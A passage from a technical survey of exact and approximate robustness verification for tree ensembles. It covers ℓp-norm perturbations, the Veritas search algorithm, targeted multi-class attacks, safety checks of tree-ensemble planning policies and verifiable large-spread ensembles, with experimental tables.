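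The lemma no longer applies if the region is not a box. An adversary may have a limited budget for the total change across all features, for example, or may be able to change only a few features. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On $\ell_p$-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, extended the multi-level method to such cases. They measure a change δ by its ℓp norm,

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_p = \Big(\sum_t |\delta_t|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

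With p = 1 this is the total change, and with p = 2 it is the straight-line distance. The ℓ∞ norm is the limit as p goes to infinity, and the ℓ0 norm is defined separately as the number of features that change.

The distance from x to a box is still easy to compute, because for every p, moving each feature just far enough to fall within the box gives the nearest point. A single tree is therefore as easy to verify as before.

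Features now share one budget, which causes a problem for ensembles. Suppose the total change in the three-tree example may be at most 0.35. A's +2 leaf is at a distance of 0.1 from x and C's +2 leaf is at 0.3, so the permitted region reaches each of them. Their boxes also intersect, but reaching both leaves takes a total change of 0.4, which exceeds the budget. Together with B's −3 leaf, they form a clique with a score of +1, even though no permitted input reaches all three leaves.

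Hossain, Fuad and colleagues (2026) prove the general point in *CERBO* that, with two or more features, no set of separate limits on the features is equivalent to a limit on their total. Their method trains boosted trees so that people can reverse an unfavourable decision with manageable effort.

Wang and colleagues solve the problem by checking each clique's distance from x. After listing the cliques of a group, the algorithm keeps a clique only if the distance from x to its common box is at most ε. The boxes still satisfy the lemma among themselves, so merging works as before. Without the check, the method would still be sound, since extra cliques can only raise the bound, but its certificates would be weaker.

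Even with the check, each group can use the whole budget separately. In the example, r* under the ℓ1 norm, which measures total change, is 0.4 (0.1 in x1 and 0.3 in x2). Merging A with B and then adding C's maximum certifies only 0.3. With a budget just above 0.3, A and B can reach −1 through a change of 0.1, while C reaches +2 through a change of slightly more than 0.3, so the sum is positive. Getting the exact r* under the ℓ1 norm requires merging all three trees, whereas merging A and B is enough under the ℓ∞ norm because x1 and x2 can change independently.

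The loss was small in Wang and colleagues' experiments. They verified ensembles of 20 trees under the ℓ1 norm, using two levels and groups of three, and compared the results with the mixed-integer program. The verified error is 100% minus the verified accuracy.

| Dataset | ε (total change) | Verified error, exact | Verified error, multi-level | Time, exact | Time, multi-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
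| breast-cancer | 0.3 | 8.03% | 8.03% | 0.036 s | 0.012 s |
| diabetes | 0.05 | 33.12% | 33.12% | 0.027 s | 0.012 s |
| Fashion-MNIST shoes | 0.1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0.091 s | 0.011 s |
| MNIST 1 vs. 5 | 0.3 | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.088 s | 0.011 s |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 0.3 | 8.6% | 8.8% | 0.098 s | 0.012 s |

These problems were easy. The exact program solved each in under a tenth of a second, and two levels of merging had already reduced the 20 trees to three groups. The models had also been trained against L-infinity perturbations. A total change of at most ε cannot move any single feature by more than ε, so every L-infinity certificate is also an ℓ1 certificate of the same radius, and many of these inputs probably had an L-infinity certificate. The results do not show how tight the ℓ1 bound would be on an ordinary model with hundreds of trees.

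L-infinity training protects less well when the ℓ1 budget is larger than the ε used in training. Wang and colleagues therefore trained ensembles directly against ℓ1 perturbations. As each tree grows, their algorithm tracks how much of an input's budget the earlier splits on the path have used, and it accounts for previous trees with the tree-by-tree bound. For five trees of depth 5 that distinguish the digits 1 and 5, with an ℓ1 budget of 0.8, the verified error was 97% after standard training, 64% after L-infinity training and 36% after ℓ1 training. However, the ordinary test error rose from 0.6% to 4.6%. On the shoe images, with a budget of 0.5, ℓ1 training lowered the verified error from 99.9% to 65% but raised the ordinary error from 4.7% to 18.7%.

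## Veritas: bounds from a search that can stop at any time

Merging tightens its bound in a few large steps, each requiring far more computation than the last. Devos and colleagues designed Veritas to search the same graph of compatible leaves in many small steps, always working on the part of the graph that currently sets the bound. A user can stop Veritas at any time and get a valid upper bound on the highest score in the region. Usually, Veritas will also have found a concrete input whose score limits how far the bound could still fall.

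### Building combinations in order of promise

Veritas treats verification as an optimisation problem:

$$\max_{x} f(x) \quad \text{subject to } C(x),$$

where f is the ensemble's score and C(x) stands for the conditions on the input. To check a negative prediction for robustness, Veritas limits x to the perturbation region, and the maximum is then the v* of the max-clique formulation. For a positive prediction, Veritas minimises the score instead.

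The search takes the trees in a fixed order and builds leaf combinations one leaf at a time. A partial combination has one leaf from each of the first m trees, and its box is the part of the region that all m leaves share. Veritas expands it by creating one new combination for each leaf of the next tree that overlaps this box. Devos and colleagues prove that this procedure can reach every feasible combination and no infeasible one.

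VoTE goes through the trees in much the same way, but depth-first. Veritas keeps all unexpanded combinations in a list and always expands the one with the highest priority. The priority of a partial combination s is

$$p(s) = g(s) + h(s),$$

where g(s) is the sum of the leaf values chosen so far. The estimate h(s) adds, for each remaining tree, the highest value of any leaf that overlaps the box of s. This is the scheme of A*, an algorithm best known for finding shortest routes, which adds the distance travelled so far to an optimistic estimate of the distance left.

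The estimate h never falls below what the remaining trees can contribute, because any complete combination that extends s takes one leaf from each remaining tree, and that leaf must overlap the box of s. h adds up the values of the best such leaves. The actual contribution can be lower than h, since the best leaves of two remaining trees may not overlap each other.

The highest priority in the list is always an upper bound on the score, because every feasible combination extends some entry in the list and scores at most that entry's priority. The bound never gets worse. Expanding a combination shrinks its box, which can only rule out leaves in the remaining trees, and the new leaf adds at most what h had already counted for its tree. When a complete combination reaches the top of the list, its priority equals its score and no other combination can beat it, so the search has found the exact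 maximum.

In the three-tree example at ε = 0.2, the search starts with no leaves and a priority of 2 + 1 + 0.5 = +3.5, which is the tree-by-tree bound. The first expansion adds the leaves of tree A:

| Leaf of A | Range of x1 | g | Best leaf of B | Best leaf of C | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.3 to 0.4 | +2 | −3 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| −2 | above 0.4, to 0.7 | −2 | +1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

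This one expansion lowers the bound from +3.5 to −0.5, which certifies the prediction. If the search continues and breaks ties in favour of longer combinations, two more expansions complete the combination +2, −3, +0.5. Its score is −0.5, so the bound was already exact.

VoTE's refinement method computes the same two numbers when it splits on tree A, but it searches depth-first. It finishes one box before it starts on the next, so an interrupted run may never have reached the box with the highest bound. Veritas always works on that box. This requires storing the whole list, though Veritas never used more than 150 megabytes of memory in the experiments of Devos and colleagues. Each priority also requires an overlap check against the leaves of all remaining trees. The worst case is no better than for merging, since the search may still have to build every combination.

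### Counterexamples from a relaxed search

The plain search may not complete a single combination until it is nearly finished. Short combinations have many trees left to estimate, and because each estimate is optimistic, they tend to rank above long combinations whose values are mostly known. To find counterexamples sooner, Veritas also uses a relaxed search with the priority

$$p_w(s) = g(s) + w \cdot h(s), \qquad 0 < w \le 1.$$

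When w is below 1, the score counts the values of chosen leaves in full but estimated values only in part, which favours longer combinations. Devos and colleagues took this idea from the Anytime Repairing A* (ARA*) algorithm. The score of a complete combination is a lower bound on the maximum. If that score is positive, any input in the combination's box is a counterexample to a negative prediction. Each time the search completes a combination, Veritas can raise w and continue with the same list instead of starting again.

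If the relaxed search finds a score S, the maximum is also guaranteed to be at most S/w, but only if no leaf value is negative. In the example at ε = 0.2, the maximum is −0.5, and dividing by w = 0.5 would give −1, which is too low to be an upper bound. Negative leaves can be handled by adding a constant to all the leaves of each tree and subtracting the constants at the end.

Adding 2, 3 and 1 to the leaves of A, B and C makes every value nonnegative and raises every score by 6. At ε = 0.4 and w = 0.5, the first leaf of A then has priority 4 + 0.5 × (0 + 3) = 5.5, and the second has 0 + 0.5 × (4 + 3) = 3.5. In the plain search, the two would tie at 7. The relaxed search follows the first leaf straight to a complete combination with a shifted score of 7 and a real score of +1. The combination's box contains counterexamples such as (0.4, 0.9).

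The guarantee is weak here. It shows only that the shifted score is at most 14 and the real score at most 8, while the plain search already has a bound of +1 after one expansion. Devos and colleagues also found that the plain search usually gives better upper bounds, so they use the relaxed search mainly to find concrete inputs.

A 2024 paper by Devos and colleagues on multi-class ensembles describes a different relaxation. Veritas considers all combinations whose priority is within a chosen tolerance of the best and uses a second rule, such as picking the longest, to choose which one to expand. The solution is then at most that tolerance below the maximum, even when scores are negative.

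### Seven datasets

Devos and colleagues also tested Veritas in the seven-dataset comparison in which they retested merging, using between 100 and 900 inputs per dataset. The table gives average times per input and, as before, average certified radii as a share of the average r*.

| Dataset | Exact time | Multi-level time | Veritas time | Multi-level ÷ r* | Veritas ÷ r* | Veritas's speed-up over exact |
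|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| covtype | 37.3 s | 2.88 s | 0.505 s | 56.9% | 99.2% | 74 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85.2 s | 0.253 s | 6.47 s | 86.8% | 90.8% | 13 |
| HIGGS | 2,640 s | 2.87 s | 1.45 s | 46.3% | 88.1% | 1,828 |
| ijcnn1 | 9.31 s | 2.82 s | 0.33 s | 90% | 99.5% | 28 |
| MNIST | 30.2 s | 4.26 s | 2.21 s | 83.5% | 85.5% | 14 |
| webspam | 36.2 s | 1.17 s | 1.34 s | 68.5% | 94.7% | 27 |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 0.66 s | 0.0707 s | 1.6 s | 91.7% | 95.1% | 0.4 |

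Veritas certified a larger average radius than merging on every dataset, and its average was always within 15% of r*. Devos and colleagues count four datasets on which it was within 5%, although the webspam average was 94.7% of r*, slightly outside that range. The gain over merging was largest on HIGGS and covtype.

Veritas was faster than merging on four datasets, but on Fashion-MNIST it took about 25 times as long to raise the ratio by four percentage points. On the 1,000-tree model for the digits 2 and 6, it was slower than both other methods. Devos and colleagues could not explain why the exact program handled such a large model so easily.

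They also measured how many inputs each method could settle within a given time. An input counted as settled if the error in its radius was smaller than merging's average error on that dataset. Veritas settled the most inputs at all or nearly all time limits on five of the six datasets they plotted. With very short limits, merging could settle more on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and webspam, because its first level removes many leaf combinations without having to compute priorities.

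Veritas's running times were also far more predictable. On covtype, the standard deviation was 0.07 seconds for Veritas and 32 seconds for merging. This helps when checking a whole training set. At the average times on HIGGS, checking 100,000 inputs would take about 3,000 days with the exact program and 40 hours with Veritas.

Gurobi, the solver behind the exact program, also maintains an upper and a lower bound on r* while it runs, so a user could stop it early. But its bounds stay far apart until just before it finishes. The exact runs took 114 hours in total, and stopping each one when its lower bound reached 80% of its upper bound would have saved only 12 minutes. HIGGS accounts for about 73 of the 114 hours, but stopping early would have saved little on the other datasets too, shortening the run by more than 5% for at most 4% of the inputs in each.

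The likely cause is the loose continuous relaxation from which the solver gets its lower bounds. The relaxation's solutions lie much closer to x than any real counterexample until the solver has fixed many tests to whole numbers. Veritas took 2.7 hours for all the experiments, and its answer was within 20% of r* in 82% of cases.

### Larger regions

The experiment with randomly chosen boxes, where merging rarely finished, comes from the first version of the Veritas paper (2020). Devos and colleagues gave Veritas and merging the same time and memory limits. Some of the boxes left nearly all the leaves reachable. The table shows how often each method found the exact maximum.

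| Dataset | Veritas, 25 trees | Merging, 25 trees | Veritas, 200 trees | Merging, 200 trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 100% | 74.2% | 86.7% | 17.5% |
| covtype | 100% | 42.5% | 46.4% | 8.1% |
| HIGGS | 74.7% | 16.4% | 13.6% | 6.7% |
| Allstate insurance claims | 85.8% | 11.1% | 10.0% | 5.3% |

With 200 trees, Veritas usually ran out of time on HIGGS and the insurance data, so the quality of its bounds mattered. Its upper bound was lower than merging's in every case. The gap between its upper and lower bounds was at most half of the upper bound in 69% of cases on HIGGS and in more than 95% on the other three datasets. For merging, the shares were between 3% and 11%. The comparison of gaps favors Veritas, however, because merging had no lower bound of its own and Devos and colleagues gave it a crude one, the sum of each group's lowest value.

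The same version of the paper also tests robustness on handwritten digits. For 1,260 pairs of an image and a rival digit, the researchers estimated how far the pixels had to change before the rival outscored the original digit. Veritas certified a larger radius than merging in 15.5% of cases and the same radius in the rest. In 99% of cases, it also proved that its radius was optimal by finding a counterexample at one distance and ruling out any at a slightly smaller one, with only one whole number of grey levels between the two distances.

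### Other conditions on the input

Some questions involve conditions that a box cannot express. For example, a model may encode the type of an action as several 0/1 features, exactly one of which must be 1. Veritas drops a partial combination as soon as no input in its box can meet the condition, because checking only at the end would waste most of the search. Dropping it early is safe because adding leaves only shrinks the box, so an impossible condition stays impossible. For complicated conditions, however, the check can be a hard satisfiability problem.

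Devos and colleagues used such conditions to examine what models had learned. One model, with 100 trees, predicted a YouTube video's views from the words in its title and description. They gave Veritas a few starting words and a limit on how many it could add. Adding "album", "video" and "remix" to "epic" and "challenge" raised the predicted number of views by almost five orders of magnitude.

Another model predicts the probability that a football shot results in a goal. Veritas generated 200 shots from outside the penalty area with the highest predicted probabilities. Some came from just in front of the area, as expected, but others came from near the corner flags. The training data contained only 11 shots from within five metres of a corner, and 8 of them were goals. The people who labelled the data probably recorded most kicks from there as passes or crosses, and as shots only when they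 led to a goal or a save. A test on ordinary match data might not have revealed the high predictions near the corners, because such shots are rare.

Veritas can also search for two inputs at once, by maximising

$$f_2(x_2) - f_1(x_1) \quad \text{subject to } C(x_1, x_2),$$

where x₁ and x₂ are now two complete inputs, and f₁ and f₂ may be the same model. For a fairness question, the condition might be that two insurance customers are identical except for their sex. Each entry in the list then holds two partial combinations, which Veritas expands in turn. For the first input, the estimate uses the lowest overlapping leaf in each remaining tree instead of the highest. Subtracting an estimate that is too low from one that is too high never underestimates the difference, so the upper bound remains valid.

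In the three-tree example, suppose two inputs agree on the first feature and may differ in the second. Bounding each tree separately puts the ensemble's scores between −6 and 5, so the first bound on the difference is 11. After Veritas has chosen leaves of A for both inputs, the bound is 7. After it has also chosen leaves of B, the bound is 3. This last bound is exact, since changing the second feature can only move tree C from −1 to +2. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) extends this question by counting the input regions where changes to chosen features can move the output by a given amount, instead of searching for one pair of inputs.

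### More than two classes

Comparing two classes at a time is correct for ordinary robustness, because the prediction changes if any other class scores higher than the original one. Devos and colleagues show in their 2024 paper that this can fail for targeted attacks, in which the adversary wants one particular class. The target class must then score higher than all the others on the same input, but separate checks may find a different input for each comparison.

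Their example is a random forest with three trees, three classes, and the features age, height and BMI. Class 0 beats class 1 only at heights below 200, and it beats class 2 only at heights of 200 or more. Both pairwise checks succeed, but no input gets class 0:

| Age | Height | BMI | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 175 | 20 | 15 | 6 | 18 | 2 |
| 32 | 201 | 20 | 16 | 20 | 8 | 1 |

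After small changes to a few leaf values, the pairwise checks can again return two inputs that miss the target, class 0, but now a third input does get class 0. Success in every pair therefore doesn't show whether any input gets the target class. But if even one pairwise check fails, no input can get the target class, because the target never outscores the other class in that pair.

Devos and colleagues extended Veritas to search for the largest lead of the target over its strongest rival:

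$$\max_{x}\Big[f_0(x) - \max_{c \ne 0} f_c(x)\Big].$$

For each remaining tree, the new estimate takes the highest overlapping leaf value for the target and the lowest for each rival. It then compares the target's total with the highest rival total. Any error makes the target's total too high or a rival's total too low, so the result is again a valid upper bound. Replacing one or both maximums with minimums gives three related questions.

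| Search over inputs | Rival | What a positive result means |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise | Strongest | Some input gets class 0 |
| Maximise | Weakest | Some input ranks class 0 above at least one other class |
| Minimise | Strongest | Every input gets class 0 |
| Minimise | Weakest | No input ranks class 0 last |

If class 0 is the original prediction, the third row is ordinary robustness. Veritas can now check this in one search instead of one per rival class.

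Devos and colleagues measured how often pairwise checks fail in practice by posing 136,000 targeted problems on seven datasets, with models small enough for every search to finish. The table shows the share of problems that the pairwise checks left open, meaning that every check succeeded but none of the inputs found had the target class. It groups these problems by whether an attack existed.

| Dataset | Classes | Boosted: attack exists | Boosted: no attack | Forest: attack exists | Forest: no attack |
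|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic image | 4 | 0% | 1% | 4% | 2% |
| Wine quality | 7 | 6% | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Dry beans | 7 | 6% | 1% | 4% | 16% |
| MNIST | 10 | 9% | 0% | 11% | 7% |
| Pen-written digits | 10 | 8% | 4% | 6% | 11% |
| Motor faults | 11 | 10% | 3% | 7% | 11% |
| Letters | 26 | 14% | 16% | 5% | 21% |

The paper's abstract describes these cases as incorrect results, but that depends on how one reads an open case. Assuming that an attack exists whenever all the pairwise checks succeed is wrong only in the "no attack" columns, which for boosted models account for at most 4% of problems on every dataset except the letters. If one uses the checks only to prove that an attack is impossible, they never lead to a false claim, but some provable cases remain unproved.

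For boosted models, searching over all classes together takes longer than checking them in pairs, because each pairwise check involves only two classes' trees. On MNIST, the joint search took 0.84 seconds on average, and all the pairwise checks together took less than 0.01 seconds. In a random forest, all classes share the same trees, so a joint search is no larger than a single pairwise check. On the letters data, the joint search took 0.02 seconds, compared with 0.21 seconds for the pairwise checks.

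### Checking a policy over many steps

A tree ensemble can also control a system by scoring each possible action and choosing the one with the highest score. Such a rule for choosing actions is called a policy, and it is safe if it never leads from a permitted starting state to an unsafe one. Checking a single decision is not enough to prove safety, because an action that looks harmless may lead to an unsafe state several steps later.

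Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, group states by which conditions from a list they meet. They connect one group to another if the policy takes at least one state in the first group to a state in the second. If no path through the groups leads from a starting state to an unsafe one, the policy is safe. An unsafe path may be an artefact of the grouping, because the state one connection leads to may not be the state the next connection starts from. The method then adds conditions to split the groups more finely and tries again.

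Checking a possible connection means finding out whether the first group contains a state where the policy chooses a given action and that action leads to the second group. This is a targeted multi-class problem, which Veritas can solve, but its multi-class version accepts only box-shaped conditions. The rules of a planning problem often link several variables, as in y − x = 3. Jain and colleagues express such rules as extra trees. For each combination of whole numbers that breaks the rule, such as x = 1 and y = 3, they add a tree that penalizes the target action for exactly that combination, by enough to keep it from getting the highest score there. The number of trees grows exponentially with the number of variables in a rule, but the rules in these problems involve few variables. For real-valued variables, Jain and colleagues build the penalties from the intervals between the ensemble's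 thresholds.

They tested the method on block stacking, package transport, a simplified Airbus logistics problem and a robot that has to avoid walls. The tree ensembles had at most 30 trees (per action, for boosted models) and learned to imitate neural networks. Veritas answered the connection questions at least ten times faster than Z3 and Gurobi, except that Gurobi was about as fast on the smallest block-stacking problems. The tree policies usually performed about as well as the networks and were almost always faster to verify. Some took seconds, while verification of the corresponding network had not finished after 12 hours. Selecting the policies may have helped, because except in the robot problem, the researchers discarded any tree policy that simulations had already shown to be unsafe.

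The tree ensembles did not always have the same safety properties as the neural networks they imitated. One of the networks could drive the robot into a wall, but the ensembles that learned from it turned away at the last step. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence, since nothing in the training rewarded it. A proof about the network would therefore not necessarily hold for the ensembles, or vice versa.

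When verification finds an unsafe policy, the next step is to repair it. *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning* (Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, 2025) generates runs that end in an unsafe state and identifies the decision in each run at which that outcome could still have been avoided. It then uses a mixed-integer program to change the leaf values as little as possible while forcing a different decision in those states. Each faulty state reaches only one leaf per tree, so few values have to change. Across 13 planning domains, the repairs nearly always made policies safer without making them worse at reaching their goals. The final verification often ran out of time, but it proved some of the repaired policies safe, and in one domain it found unsafe runs that the earlier tests had not found.

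A newer method, from Schubert and Höller's *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search* (2026), does not use Veritas. It represents sets of states as binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs of yes/no tests. Starting from all the initial states, it repeatedly computes every state the policy can reach next, until it finds an unsafe state or no new states appear. The best version computes the policy's decisions only for newly reached states.

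Within 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory, this version settled 27 of 30 policies, compared with 26 for the method of Jain and colleagues. The difference in speed was much larger. On four medium-sized block-stacking policies, the new method took between 8 and 138 seconds, while the older one took between 19 and 3,153 seconds. Another version of the new method splits boxes tree by tree, much as VoTE does, and stops when no other action can overtake the leading one. It settled two policies that neither of the others settled. All 30 policies use whole-number variables with a limited range, so the comparison does not cover problems with continuous variables, like the robot's.

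## Ensembles built so that exact verification is fast

The verifiers described so far accept any trained ensemble, so the NP-completeness result of Kantchelian and colleagues applies to all of them. That result does not rule out fast exact methods for restricted kinds of ensembles. Someone who needs certificates can therefore train an ensemble that is easy to verify, an approach Calzavara and colleagues call verifiable learning.

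### Boosted stumps

A stump is a tree with a single test. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, showed that boosted stumps are easy to verify exactly under L-infinity perturbations. Each stump depends on one feature, so the score splits into one part per feature:

$$f(x) = g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + \dots + g_d(x_d),$$

where g_j is the sum of all stumps that test feature j. In the L-infinity ball, moving one feature does not restrict the others. The highest score in the region is therefore the sum of the highest values of the parts:

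$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} f(x+\delta) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \; \max_{|\delta_j| \le \varepsilon} g_j(x_j+\delta_j).$$

Each g_j is a step function that jumps at the thresholds on feature j. To find its maximum, the verifier sorts these thresholds, starts at the left end of the feature's interval and adds the jumps one by one, keeping the highest running total. Sorting takes the most time, so the whole check runs in O(m log m) for m stumps. (In this section, m is the number of trees, which earlier formulas call K.)

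The three-tree example can be rewritten as a stump ensemble, because tree C equals the sum of two stumps on x2. The first gives −1 when x2 ≤ 0.6 and +0.5 otherwise, and the second gives 0 when x2 ≤ 0.8 and +1.5 otherwise. At ε = 0.2, trees A and B together give at most −1, and the stumps on x2 together give at most +0.5. The exact maximum is therefore −0.5, whereas the tree-by-tree bound was +3.5.

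Stumps cannot represent interactions between features, which usually makes them less accurate. In Andriushchenko and Hein's experiments with standard training, boosted trees of depth 4 had a lower test error than boosted stumps on seven of eight datasets. On the digits 2 and 6, for example, the error was 0.4% for trees and 1.7% for stumps.

For deeper trees, whose values do not split by feature, Andriushchenko and Hein use the tree-by-tree bound. To make this bound as favourable as possible, they train each new tree to minimise a loss computed from the bound instead of from the ordinary score. The table compares the bound with the exact result from the mixed-integer program for trees of depth 4. Robust error is the share of test inputs that the model misclassifies or that an adversary can cause it to misclassify.

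| Dataset | ε | Standard: exact robust error | Standard: bound | Trained on the bound: exact robust error | Trained on the bound: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.3 | 81.0% | 81.8% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| diabetes | 0.05 | 55.2% | 61.7% | 35.7% | 35.7% |
| cod-rna | 0.025 | 37.6% | 47.1% | 21.3% | 21.4% |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 0.3 | 89.6% | 100% | 3.8% | 4.1% |

For the specially trained models, the bound from the verifier that needs the least computation was within half a percentage point of the exact value on all eight datasets. The position of the thresholds may explain this. On the digits, nearly all thresholds lay between 0.3 and 0.7, while more than 80% of MNIST pixels are exactly 0 or 1. A change of 0.3 cannot push such a pixel across most of these thresholds, so the region touches few leaves and the bound combines few incompatible ones. The bound is not guaranteed to be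 this tight on other datasets.

### Why other norms are harder

Under the ℓ1 norm, one limit applies to the total change across all features, so the maximum can no longer be computed separately for each feature. The adversary must weigh the distance to each threshold against the resulting rise in the score. In the three-tree example, the score at x is −6. Moving x1 by 0.1 adds 4 points. Moving x2 by slightly more than 0.1 adds 1.5, and moving it by slightly more than 0.3 adds 3. The adversary needs at least 6 points and can only get them by combining the 4 with the 3, which takes a total change of slightly more than 0.4.

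Exact verification of a stump ensemble is a knapsack problem, in which one picks items with given weights and values to get the most value without exceeding a weight limit. Wang and colleagues show that any knapsack problem can be written as a stump ensemble. Each item becomes a stump on its own feature. The item's weight sets the distance to the threshold, and its value sets the change in the score. Exact verification of stumps is therefore NP-complete for every ℓp norm with p between 0 and infinity.

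Exact verification of stump ensembles is also easy under the ℓ0 norm, which limits only how many features change. The verifier finds the largest change in the score that each feature can cause, then adds up the k largest, where k is the number of features allowed to change. This takes O(m + d log d) time. Wang and colleagues tested stump ensembles trained against L-infinity perturbations. An adversary who could change one pixel raised the error on the digits 1 and 5 to only 4.5%. Changing one feature raised the error to 96% on the breast-cancer data and to 100% on the diabetes data, which has eight features.

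For the norms in between, they round the budget to a grid and use dynamic programming. For each budget value on the grid, the algorithm stores the worst score the adversary can reach with the features processed so far. It rounds in the adversary's favour, so the result is sound. With 20 stumps and the ℓ1 norm, the algorithm's verified error was at most 0.1 percentage points above the exact value on five datasets, and it was 40 to 120 times faster than the mixed-integer program.

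### Keeping thresholds apart

Large-spread ensembles allow trees of any depth but restrict how close thresholds in different trees can be. Calzavara and colleagues call an ensemble large-spread for a given ε if any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than 2ε apart. Thresholds within the same tree can be any distance apart.

An adversary can push a feature across a threshold only if the input's value for that feature is within ε of the threshold. No value is within ε of two thresholds that are more than 2ε apart, so for any given input, changing a feature can alter the path through at most one tree. Attacks on different trees therefore use different features, and the adversary can combine them without interference. Any reachable leaf of one tree is thus compatible with any reachable leaf of another, and the graph in the max-clique formulation has an edge between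 every such pair.

In the three-tree example, A and B have thresholds at 0.4 and 0.6 on x1. These are 0.2 apart, so the ensemble is large-spread only for ε below 0.1. Moving B's threshold to 0.85 would make it large-spread for ε = 0.2. For the input (0.5, 0.5), A could still reach +2, but B could give only −3 and C at most +0.5. The tree-by-tree bound would then equal the exact maximum, −0.5. But moving the threshold also changes predictions. The score for the input (0.7, 0.9) would fall from +1 to −3.

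Calzavara and colleagues first applied this idea to ensembles in which each tree casts one vote and the majority wins. The number of trees, m, is odd to avoid ties, and N is the total number of nodes in all the trees. Their tool, CARVE, works in three steps:

1. For each tree, it finds the smallest perturbation that makes the tree vote for the wrong class. One traversal per tree is enough, which takes O(N) time in total. A tree that already votes wrongly gets the distance 0.
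2. It sorts the trees by this distance, which takes O(m log m) time.
3. It takes the (m + 1)/2 smallest distances, just enough for a majority, and combines them into the size of a single attack. If this exceeds ε, or if too few trees can change their votes, the prediction is robust.

Because the individual attacks use different features, the size of the combined attack is the ℓp norm of the list of their distances, or the sum of the distances under ℓ0. Suppose five trees all vote correctly, and three of them can be flipped at distances of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. The adversary must flip all three to change the prediction, which takes a combined attack of size 0.04 under ℓ∞, about 0.046 under ℓ2 and 0.07 under ℓ1. If ε is 0.05, the prediction is robust under ℓ1 but not under the other two norms.

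The total time is O(N + m log m) for every norm. Picking the trees that need the smallest perturbations to change their votes is optimal because all votes count equally. Under the L-infinity norm, sorting is unnecessary because counting the trees that can change their vote within ε is enough.

### How training enforces the condition

An ordinary forest almost never satisfies the large-spread condition. Calzavara and colleagues found that every pair of trees in their scikit-learn forests violated it, because the same important features appeared in many trees, often with identical thresholds. Even if a forest contains enough compatible trees, finding a large-spread subset of a given size is NP-hard.

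Their training algorithm therefore combines selection with changes to the thresholds. It trains up to six times as many trees as needed and starts with a random one. It then repeatedly picks the tree that conflicts with the chosen trees on the fewest features. Wherever two thresholds are too close, it pushes them apart by a random amount (between ε and 1.5ε on each side in the timing experiments). This can create new conflicts, so the algorithm repeats the step until none remain. If it reaches a set number of rounds first, it discards the tree. The leaves keep their votes even though different inputs may now reach them.

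Adding a tree becomes harder as the ensemble grows. To reduce this difficulty, the algorithm can divide the features into groups, train a large-spread ensemble with fewer trees on each group and merge the results. Trees from different groups share no features, so they cannot conflict. However, each tree can then use only its own group's features, and too many groups can reduce accuracy.

Training took less than 150 seconds for ensembles of up to 75 trees with a maximum depth of 6. With 101 trees and the largest ε, it took 137 seconds on the digits and 1,835 seconds on webspam. Many webspam features are close to 0 for most inputs, so the ordinary thresholds are crowded together and hard to separate.

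### Boosted trees

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* extends the approach to models that sum real-valued leaf outputs. Its training algorithm, a modified version of LightGBM, enforces the condition as the trees grow. Once a tree has used a threshold, later trees may not use any threshold within 2ε of it on the same feature. Each boosted tree is trained to correct the errors of earlier trees, so later trees can partly compensate for the excluded thresholds. Training stops early if no useful thresholds remain.

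Under the L-infinity norm, the verifier (CARVE-GBM) finds the reachable leaf that most helps the adversary in each tree and adds up these leaves' values, all in O(N) time. This sum is the tree-by-tree bound, which is exact here because all reachable leaves are compatible.

Other norms again lead to a knapsack problem. The leaves that take the smallest perturbation to reach may not change the score the most, so the adversary cannot simply start with the trees that need the least perturbation, as with majority voting. The paper proves that verification is NP-hard for finite p ≥ 1. This also follows from the construction of Wang and colleagues, which uses each feature in only one stump and is therefore large-spread for any ε. Spreading the thresholds thus cannot remove this source of difficulty.

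CARVE-GBM solves the knapsack problem by dynamic programming, choosing at most one leaf per tree. For norms such as ℓ1, it multiplies the distances by a power of ten to turn them into whole numbers. The running time grows with the size of these numbers, so each extra decimal place can make verification ten times slower. The method stays sound if distances are rounded down and the budget is rounded up, but it may then fail to certify some robust inputs.

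The paper also claims that verification is NP-hard under the ℓ0 norm, but the proof seems to be wrong. The proof represents a whole number s by a tree that tests s features, so a 30-digit number would require an impossibly large tree. The paper's own algorithm also goes through the leaves once for each number of features the adversary may change. The adversary never needs to change more features than the trees test, so the algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the ensemble. The table includes this correction.

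| Ensemble | L-infinity | ℓ0 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and other finite p ≥ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted stumps | O(m log m) | O(m + d log d) | NP-complete |
| Large-spread, majority vote | O(N + m log m) | O(N + m log m) | O(N + m log m) |
| Large-spread, boosted | O(N) | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Arbitrary trees | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

The condition is much stricter under ℓ0. An adversary who can set a feature to any value can cross all its thresholds, so no two trees may share a feature. An ensemble for a dataset with 15 features could then have at most 15 trees.

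### Accuracy and robustness in the experiments

Calzavara and colleagues compared large-spread ensembles with ordinary forests on four two-class problems: T-shirts versus dresses, the digit 2 versus the digit 6, malware detection (the REWEMA dataset) and webspam. The table shows the results for 101 trees with a maximum depth of 6 under the L-infinity norm. CARVE verified the large-spread ensembles, and Silva verified the ordinary forests with a limit of one second per input.

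| Dataset | ε | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Verified accuracy, ordinary | Verified accuracy, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 0.005 | 96% | 96% | 91% | 93% |
| Clothing | 0.015 | 96% | 92% | 51 ± 1% | 89% |
| Digits | 0.005 | 99% | 99% | 94% | 97% |
| Digits | 0.015 | 99% | 99% | 67 ± 5% | 94% |
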